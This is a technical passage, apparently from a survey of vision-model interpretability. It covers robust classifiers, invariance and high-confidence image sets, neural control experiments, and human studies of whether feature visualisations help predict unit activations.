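Matching keeps an image close to a photograph at the chosen layer. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for images that are as different as possible. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, takes a reference image $x_0$ and a target unit $u$, such as the output unit for "cup", and pursues two goals:

$$\text{maximise } \|\Phi_k(x) - \Phi_k(x_0)\| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{minimise } |a_u(x) - a_u(x_0)|.$$

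Here $\Phi_k$ is the activation vector at an earlier stage $k$, or the pixels themselves. The first goal is to "stretch" the image away from the reference at that stage, and the second is to keep the unit's activation nearly the same. An evolutionary search changes the 4,096 inputs of an image generator by Dosovitskiy and Brox and keeps the candidates that are the best compromises between the two goals.

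Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When they stretched the pixels, the new images were an average distance of 271 from the reference, out of a maximum of about 388. The units' activation fell by 34% on average, so they were only roughly invariant to the changes.

Stretching the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the object's pose or produced several copies of it.

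The reference photographs came from 12 categories, and 25 people sorted the resulting images into those categories. Images from the robust network were easier to recognise than those from a standard ResNet-50 at all three stages. The gap narrowed when the stretching was applied deeper in the network, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. People had classified images that maximise the robust network's units about as accurately as photographs, so an experiment with only those images would have missed the decline in recognition for the robust network.

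The decline probably occurs because the output unit is a single weighted sum of deep features. Many combinations of features give the same sum, and the search finds one far from the original. It can therefore remove anything about a cup that has little weight in the sum. This does not happen with metamers, because matching preserves all the features of the chosen layer.

The generator, which was trained to produce natural-looking images, may account for part of the narrowing. The standard network's images lacked the fine-grained noise typical of other searches, and without the generator that network might have done much worse. The decline did not appear with every type of adversarial training. For a network trained against changes limited separately at each pixel, recognition stayed high or rose with depth, although those images were tested only on other robust networks.

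### All the images a network confidently calls a cat

A class probability is a single number, so far more images share a high probability than share a whole activation vector. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli try to measure how large this set is. For class $c$ and images with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, they study

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

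They call it the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from an image with random pixel values, follow the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$, and reset any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop once $p(c \mid x)$ exceeds 90%. They repeat this up to a million times to produce a cloud of images.

Salvatore and colleagues measure the dimension of this cloud in two ways. The first is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions, it is

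$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 4/2 = 2 for variances of 1, 1 and 0, because the points spread equally in two directions. It is 25/17, or about 1.5, for variances of 4, 1 and 0, because most of the spread is in one direction.

The second measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the cloud with its distance to the second nearest. For a cloud of dimension $d$, the second distance is typically $2^{1/d}$ times the first, which is 1.41 times in two dimensions and 1.035 times in twenty, so the distances are almost equal when $d$ is large. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with $d$, so for the networks it gives only a lower bound.

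For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the second measure gave at least 500. Real photographs of a single class scored about 10 and 20 on the two measures. On ImageNet, where the threshold was 80%, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The sampled images looked like noise.

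CLIP gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption's vector, about twice the value for typical photographs. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and was no different for a string of meaningless letters. All the images looked like noise. Fort and Whitaker had obtained coherent pictures from CLIP by searching at several resolutions, so the search method can affect whether the images from a given network are recognisable.

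### What the dimension measures

The set of images with a probability above 90% has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, because a small enough change in any direction keeps an image in the set. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread across those dimensions, which depends on where the search starts. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, so if a tiny change to a noise image is enough to reach 90%, the samples keep almost all of that spread.

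This appears to happen in standard networks, where the distance from the starting noise to the final image was close to zero compared with the distance in the most robust networks. The figure of 3,060 therefore roughly means that almost every noise image is very close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. The network still differs strikingly from people, who see no cat in any of these images.

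People also recognise cats in noisy photographs and drawings, so clean photographs may be only a small part of what people would call a cat. Noise alone would not account for the gap, because adding noise with as much total variance as the photographs would raise a participation ratio of 10 only to about 40.

### The trend over 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 measurements on 18 networks, from standard to very robust. The sets of more robust networks tended to have lower dimension and lie further from random images. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios that averaged about 250 over the ten classes.

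The table lists four of the networks and, for the two most robust, the participation ratios of the classes whose samples people could recognise. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images a network classifies correctly under an attack that changes each value by up to 8/255.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
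| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | dog, horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | horse, dog, deer |

On ImageNet, samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects. Salvatore and colleagues judged the samples from both datasets by eye.

Not all robust classifiers produce recognisable samples. The second network in the table resists attacks on 43% of images, yet its samples show nothing recognisable. Engstrom and colleagues' reconstructions from a robust network looked much better, but they matched 2,048 activations recorded from a photograph, which constrains the image far more than searching for a high class probability does.

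The 90% threshold also affects the comparison, because it excludes many real photographs of the class. When robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, they typically give its class a probability of only 60–70%. The network classifies the recognisable horse images more confidently than it classifies most photographs of horses.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks can't become fully robust until the dimension of these sets falls to roughly the human level. The trend is consistent with this, but it does not show that the high dimension causes the weakness. If small changes to an input can push a network to any label, the network will have low robust accuracy and a search starting from noise will also reach its sets quickly, so the two measurements may largely reflect the same property.

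### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

The noise images show that a classifier accepts things people would not call objects at all. The classifier was trained only to tell objects apart, so Reznik and colleagues consider choosing between two objects a fairer test. They note that earlier searches for disagreements between robust networks changed pixels directly and often produced unrecognisable images. They searched the inputs of BigGAN instead, so that every picture contained something like an object.

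For each pair of robust classifiers, an evolutionary search assigned the two classifiers different targets from eight classes. For example, it looked for a picture that one classifier rated as very probably a lion and the other as very probably a race car. Ten people chose between the two labels for each of the 1,008 pictures.

On pictures made to target them, the classifiers agreed with people about half the time. The two classifiers in a pair had to average 50%, which makes this result less damning, but one could still have scored far above the other. In simulations where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched those choices 85.5–87.9% of the time. In the real data, the most uneven split within a pair was 42.1% to 57.9%, and no split differed significantly from even.

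Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3–54.5% of the time. The same was true when participants said they were certain, so unclear pictures do not explain the result.

The 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures provide stronger evidence, because nothing forced their average agreement with participants to be 50%. It was 67.3%, well below the 81.3% agreement between participants. Individual classifiers ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. Pairs of these classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with participants.

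These pictures were chosen because they divide robust classifiers, so agreement on ordinary photographs would be higher. But people saw the same pictures and were more consistent. Part of the failure is also specific to each network. Each of the four original classifiers agreed with people much more often on pictures aimed at the other three (64.6–72.0% of the time) than on pictures aimed at it.

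### Changing what people see

Other experiments suggest that robust networks and people have a good deal in common. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to design changes to photographs and tested them on people. Each change had a total length of at most 30, or about 8% of the brightness range per value if spread evenly over the picture. Random changes of that size don't normally alter people's answers.

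Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". Changes designed on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on their answers. When the changes were designed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When those changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, under the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect.

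People and robust networks did not match exactly. Changes had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network. The strength of the adversarial training also mattered, as a network trained against changes of length 1 was less effective than one trained against changes of length 3.

Gaziv and colleagues also started from uniform noise, and people chose the intended category for the resulting images 70% of the time. For some categories, the images were often unconvincing. Noise contains no competing object, so a faint trace of a frog may be enough for someone to pick "frog" when they have to choose one of nine answers. People therefore may not have seen a clear object in 70% of the images.

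### Controlling neurons in monkeys

A similar comparison is possible with individual recording sites in the brain. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. They fitted two models to each site's responses to 800 photographs, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

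Prince and colleagues then used each model to change ten photographs in small steps intended to raise or lower a site's firing by specific amounts. For five sites in the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.855 for the robust model's images and 0.470 for the standard model's. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust model's images emphasised the outlines of faces, while the standard model's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. A conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), reports that an adversarially trained vision transformer also controlled neurons consistently.

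*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two models can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ in how well they can be used to control it. Photographs vary little in their finest detail, so fitting a model to them hardly constrains the weights on that detail. Errors in those weights do not affect predictions for photographs, but a search that follows the weights to construct an image will add fine detail that the neuron does not respond to.

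For example, suppose a neuron responds to the sum of two neighbouring pixels, which are equal in every photograph. A model with weights $(5, -3)$ predicts its responses to photographs as well as one with the correct weights, $(1, 1)$. A change of length 1 along $(1, 1)$ raises the response by 1.41, as both models predict. A change of the same length along $(5, -3)$ raises it by only 0.34, although the faulty model predicts 5.83. This fits another finding by Wang and colleagues, that some models that cannot control neurons can correctly predict which images made by other models will succeed.

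In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change the activity of chosen sites in three monkeys without affecting neighbouring sites. Using a robust ResNet-50, they typically shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal responses, and unintended shifts were about 2.6 times smaller. The network predicted larger and more precise effects than they measured.

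The changes to the pictures were nearly invisible to the researchers. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same visual experience. If so, controlling these neurons does not guarantee that people will recognise what a network recognises, and the experiments on human judgements are more direct evidence of whether they do.

### How both results can be true

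The experiments with altered photographs test whether people respond to changes that affect the network. Metamers and samples of high-confidence images test whether the network responds to everything that matters to people, and a network that does well on the first test can do badly on this one.

For example, suppose the three-pixel unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is a network's score for "cat", and a person sees a cat whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.5 and $x_3$ is below 0.5. A search that follows the gradient from $(0.6, 0.6, 0.2)$ to $(0.8, 0.8, 0.2)$ raises the score, and the person begins to see a cat. But the network gives the same score to $(0.8, 0.8, 0.9)$, where the person sees no cat. If the third pixel is random, as in a search that starts from noise, the person will see no cat in half of the high-scoring images.

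A photograph already has suitable values for much of what the network ignores, and a short search that starts from it can leave those values intact. Searches for metamers start from noise, so they have to recover everything through the network. Reznik and colleagues look for images that exploit differences between classifiers. They consider their results consistent with the experiments on people and monkeys, because a network can share some of people's sensitivities and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places than people do.

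People may have blind spots of their own, but researchers can't search for them as they do in networks, because they have no gradient for an individual's visual system. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable in a system that recognises objects, since changes in training and design reduced them in their networks. Reznik and colleagues' comparison of individuals gives some evidence that people differ less from one another than robust networks do, but their pictures were designed to make networks disagree, not people.

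## Whether the images help an observer predict a unit's response

The metamer experiments tested whether people recognise what a synthetic image depicts. But someone can recognise a dog's face in a feature visualisation and still be wrong about which photographs excite the unit. A more practical test is to show an observer the visualisation and ask for a prediction: which of two new images excites the unit more, or which of two changes to an image matters more to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as

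$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

Guessing between two options is right half the time, but the second term can be higher because people can sometimes work out the answer from the two images alone.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave people this test for channels in the middle layers of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one of those that activated a channel most and one of those that activated it least, and had to say which activated it more. The two photographs appeared beside nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it very little. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method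 from *Feature Visualization*, or other ImageNet photographs.

Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images, but the photographs helped more. The ten participants, all familiar with neural networks, were right 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

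Each margin is two standard errors of the average over participants. If the experiment were repeated many times with similar people, the range within one margin of the measured average would contain the true average about 95% of the time. With ten people, a margin of 4 points means that individual scores typically differed from the average by about 6 points. The margins do not include variation from the choice of the 45 channels.

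A second experiment had 23 participants, including people with no knowledge of neural networks, and covered 80 channels. With the same number of reference images as in the first experiment, participants were right 91 ± 3% of the time with photographs and 72 ± 4% with synthetic images, a wider gap than before. When the only reference was one strongly activating image, they were right 73 ± 4% of the time with a photograph and 64 ± 5% with a synthetic image. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. In the first experiment, channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier to predict than random ones.

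Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi defended image priors with the same argument.

The results also varied between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, nine of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and only four with photographs, while for another the result was reversed. With only ten answers per channel, these differences could be due to chance, but researchers still have good reason to look at both kinds of image.

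### Covering part of a photograph

When several things appear together in photographs, as with the bird on a branch, the photographs may not show which one excites a unit. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that a synthetic image isolates the cause.

If this is right, synthetic images should be especially helpful for predicting how a unit's response changes when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 18 GoogLeNet channels. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with part of it covered by a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

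Fifty crowdworkers took the test with each of four kinds of reference image, and another fifty took it with none. Two of the researchers also completed all the trials to estimate how well a motivated expert could do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with margins of two standard errors.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
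| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. Crowdworkers scored about 7 points higher with synthetic images than with no images. If the groups are independent, the margin of error on that difference is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ points, so the benefit is probably between 2 and 12 points. The difference between synthetic images and photographs is 0 ± 5 points. A large advantage for synthetic images is therefore unlikely, though the experiment does not prove that the two are equally good.

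People who saw no reference images were right more than half the time, probably because they assumed that covering something prominent would matter more. A similar rule, always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the photograph, gives 63% correct answers, and so does always choosing the one that hides less of the main object. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet the best group of crowdworkers beat them by only about 4 percentage points.

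People who saw synthetic images were about as accurate as those who saw photographs, but they were less consistent with one another in which trials they got right. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of participants scored 0.14 with synthetic images and 0.33 with photographs.

### Larger networks and a robust one

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and newer networks might have units that are easier to understand. A larger network could give each feature its own unit instead of making several features share one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph test again, this time on nine networks. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of ImageNet's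 roughly one million photographs. At least 63 people judged 84 randomly chosen units from each network.

Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made the units easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and few of the differences between networks were significant. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet.

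Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from the standard ResNet-50, and more than those from any other network tested except GoogLeNet. This is direct evidence that adversarial training makes feature visualisations more informative as well as better-looking. But even for this network, photographs helped people much more than synthetic images did.

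These scores come from an easy version of the test, in which the two photographs are near the extremes of the unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a harder version on two ResNet-50s, one standard and one trained on captions. They used photographs around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and made a similar change at the bottom. Scores with photographs as references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. An image that correctly shows what activates a unit most may therefore do little to help an observer predict its response to less extreme photographs.

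Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy when they used synthetic images. Confident answers were more often right than less confident ones for at most two networks, compared with almost all the networks when participants used photographs.

### Replacing people with a similarity score

Testing people is too slow and expensive to cover every unit in a network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating reference images, $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a test photograph $q$ and a set of references. If $q^+$ is the photograph with the higher activation and $q^-$ the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

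$$p = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big).$$

The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability moves away from one half. Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has 0.45 and 0.5. The sum in brackets is 0.25, which is positive, so the probability of the right answer is above one half. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such choices.

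The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's results for individual units. Even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82, because each human result rests on only about 30 answers. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the scores to pick units from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 that should be especially easy or hard, and results from 236 new participants confirmed these predictions. These tests used photographs as references. With synthetic references, the scores still closely matched people's average results for each network.

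Zimmermann and colleagues used the method to score over 70 million units in 835 networks, with photographs as references. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 they followed through training, the average score peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell as accuracy rose. They suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones that people find harder to identify.

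DreamSim compares pictures by overall appearance. Its only information about the unit is which reference images activate it strongly or weakly, and it does not infer what those images have in common. Since it still predicts people's success so well, people may also be matching pictures by overall appearance. A high score in this test therefore does not show that someone has worked out which property of the pictures the unit responds to.

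### Editing one feature and decoding the result

A test is harder to pass by judging overall resemblance if the two pictures look alike. Gu and colleagues built such a test for sparse autoencoder features, along with RecSAEI, a method for explaining those features. They wanted to distinguish features that are active in the same places, such as one for the presence of a pattern and another for its density.

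RecSAEI starts with a photograph that strongly activates the chosen feature. A vision encoder represents each patch $p$ of the photograph as a vector $h_p$, in which feature $k$ has activation $z_{p,k}$ and corresponds to a direction $w_k$. The method changes the vector to

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The method edits only the patches where the feature is most active, runs the rest of the encoder, and uses a trained decoder to turn the result into a picture. The observer can then compare pictures with the feature weakened and strengthened. Photographs suggested that one feature might respond to pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail, or a bird in flight. In the edited pictures, the tail became whiter as the feature grew stronger.

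The observer was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra. For each of 1,000 features, it received five pairs of photographs and had to choose the photograph in each pair that activated the feature more. The encoder represented the two photographs similarly overall, but the feature's activation differed greatly between them. The table shows the observer's accuracy, in per cent, for two encoders on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

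| What the model saw | NABirds: DINOv3 | NABirds: SigLIP 2 | ImageNet: DINOv3 | ImageNet: SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| The same, with edited reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Weakly activating photographs helped more than reconstructions in every column, and on two other datasets, one of birds and one of cars. Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph improved the result in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and dataset, but never by more than 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so a single gain of this size is weak evidence. But because the gains are consistent, reconstructions probably do help slightly, at least for birds and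 cars.

For DINOv3 on ImageNet, adding reconstructions to the strongly activating photographs lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, a statistically significant drop. The edits may sometimes be misleading, because a reconstruction meant to show more of a feature can contain less of it. When Gu and colleagues passed edited pictures back through the encoder, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

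### What a correct prediction leaves open

The three-pixel unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ shows how an observer can predict activations without understanding their cause. Suppose the three pixels are equal in every photograph. An observer who believes the unit responds to the third pixel will choose correctly between any two photographs with different activations, although the unit ignores that pixel. Covering the third pixel alone would expose the mistake, but covering all three would not. The occlusion experiment has the same weakness because its square covers about a sixth of a photograph 224 pixels wide, so it may hide a dog's eye together with much of its face.

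The example also shows when the defence of synthetic images is right. Without a prior, a search that maximises $h$ leaves the third pixel at its starting value, so an observer can compare results from several random starts and see that this pixel doesn't matter. But if the search also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, the third pixel may rise along with the first two, making the synthetic image as ambiguous as the photographs. Priors that make an image look natural can bring back the correlations that the search was supposed to remove.

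All these tests use photographs from existing datasets, so they don't measure whether the reconstructed images reveal a unit's response to something those photographs don't contain, such as static that an attacker could use.

The results also depend on the observer. A person may fail because a texture is unfamiliar or hard to compare with a photograph, even if the synthetic image shows exactly what the unit responds to. Experts gained little in these experiments, but they couldn't use a researcher's normal methods, such as altering an image and measuring the activation again. The form of the explanation also affected a language model's accuracy. In a smaller test on NABirds, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 72.9% of the time when it saw all the pictures, but 67.1% when it had only a one-sentence description it had written from them.

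The results so far give little support to the claim that synthetic images help people identify what causes a unit's response better than photographs do. The occlusion experiment tested this most directly and found no advantage, but it used only 18 channels of one standard network and one method of making the images. The method matters, because people who saw MACO's images did better at a similar task than people who saw images from the older Fourier method. A stronger test would use an adversarially trained network, whose units can yield recognisable images without a prior, and would hide smaller parts of each photograph.

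## Whether synthetic images are processed like natural ones

Photographs helped people predict a unit's response at least as well as feature visualisations, and usually better. One possible reason is that a classifier processes the two kinds of image differently. If a visualisation for "cat" raises the cat logit through units that photographs of cats leave inactive, it is a poor guide to how the network recognises a cat in a photograph. Researchers can check for such differences without human judges by comparing the activations that the two kinds of image produce throughout the network.

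### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made this comparison in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images for each class's output unit, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they then measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class
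- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a visualisation of its class

They left out photographs that the network misclassified. They also sampled the pairs, because comparing all of them would have taken about 1,800 years.

They compared activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. Suppose four units have activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for one photograph and 9, 2, 4 and 1 for another. Only the middle two units swap ranks, so the correlation is 0.8. If a visualisation produces activations of 12, 40, 6 and 25 in the same units, its correlation with the first photograph is 0.

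Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the result for each layer using the two kinds of photograph pair as reference points:

$$\frac{s_{\text{visualisation}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that visualisations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

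The value stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a cat photograph had about as little in common with a cat visualisation as with a photograph of a pizza. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same overall result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its fine detail, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. The late rise is less informative, because the search maximises an output unit that depends directly on the last layers, and similar activations there can arise in different ways.

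To check whether any unfamiliar picture would do badly on this test, they recalculated the reference points with two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO, which has none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. A moderate change in the kind of photograph therefore does not explain the result, although visualisations may be much further from the training images than NINCO is.

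Layout could explain part of the difference. The test compares activations position by position, so a visualisation covered in cats' eyes could score low because it activates the right channels in the wrong places. Photographs of a class also vary in layout, but they often have one object near the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much layout matters.

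A visualisation can also pass the test and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would produce natural activations throughout the network, but a viewer might conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Anyone who can modify a network can make its visualisations unrelated to how it behaves on photographs. Even in an unmodified network, the image that maximises a unit says little about the unit's response to other images. A one-pixel image is enough to show why. Let $x$ be the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two units:

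$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad g(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ give 0 for black and 1 for white, so a white pixel is a correct visualisation of either. But $f$ stays at 0 until the pixel is brighter than mid-grey, while $g$ reaches 1 by mid-grey. An observer who sees only the black and white pixels must make the same prediction for both units. At mid-grey, a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for each, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. The observer also cannot tell whether the unit's response to mid-grey is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

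Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images with $d$ values between 0 and 1 to activations between 0 and 1. The observer receives the best possible visualisations, along with their activations:

$$M(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

The observer then applies some rule $D$ that turns this information into a predicted activation for every image. The error is the largest difference between prediction and truth over all images. Always guessing halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ keeps the error to half the range or less. The main theorem states that, for every rule $D$ and every function $f$ in certain classes, the same class contains a function $f'$ with $M(f') = M(f)$ and

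$$\max_x \big| f'(x) - D(M(f'))(x) \big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error than the halfway guess, which ignores what the visualisations look like. If the function is a black box, meaning that the observer knows nothing else about it, the observer cannot reliably predict it from its extremes. Knowing that the function is a neural network, or even one that fits some distribution of data as well as possible, does not help. The table shows what further knowledge would be enough.

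| What the observer knows about the unit | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is constant, or a straight line in one pixel | Exact prediction |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | Exact prediction in some cases, nothing in others |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | At best an error of a quarter of the range |
| It cannot be steeper than a known limit | Useful prediction only if the limit is low |
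| It is monotonic or piecewise linear | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is a neural network, or nothing is known | Nothing better than the halfway guess |

The limit on steepness matters most for robust classifiers, whose output changes slowly. If the activation of the one-pixel unit can change by at most 1.2 per unit of brightness, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at mid-grey. If the limit is 2, both $f$ and $g$ are possible again, so knowing the limit doesn't help. Its usefulness depends on the ratio of the steepest possible slope to the average slope between the two extremes. Suppose a change of length 10 can take a robust network's class probability from 0 to 1, while the images with the lowest and highest probability are 200 apart. The steepest slope is then at least 20 times the average, far above the factor of 2 at which the guarantee disappears.

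When a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, a constraint on the search can add information. The units $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both have a minimum at $(0, 1)$ and a maximum at $(1, 0)$, but at $(1, 1)$ one gives 1 and the other 0. Capping each pixel separately means that these extreme images don't show the sizes of the weights. If the search instead limits the total length of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, the image that maximises a linear unit is proportional to its weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularising the search could make prediction reliable in such cases. There is no comparable guarantee for deeper units.

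### Trained networks and intermediate activations

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a misleading unit always exists, and a large error on a single image is enough to satisfy it. It does not show that training produces such a unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn during training, but they leave open how often this happens.

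Borowski and colleagues found that people did well above chance with synthetic images, so the images cannot be misleading for most of the channels tested. This does not contradict the theorem. An observer who is right about one unit would be wrong about some other unit with the same visualisations, but this does not matter if trained networks rarely contain the other unit. However, the participants chose between photographs near the two ends of the channel's range, where even $f$ and $g$ agree, and Zimmermann and colleagues found synthetic images almost useless for less extreme photographs.

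If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should find units that are closer to linear easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units by starting a search from highly activating photographs and measuring how much the gradient changed direction along the way. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

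Looking at a unit's whole range of activations captures effects that the highest activations miss. To estimate how much is missed, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, even though its effect on each of them was about eight times its effect on a typical photograph. The top tenth accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

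A unit can also respond to different things at different levels of activation. One unit in the last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals. A picture of a ski slope would correctly visualise this unit but would not show its response to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled", fitted to all its activations.

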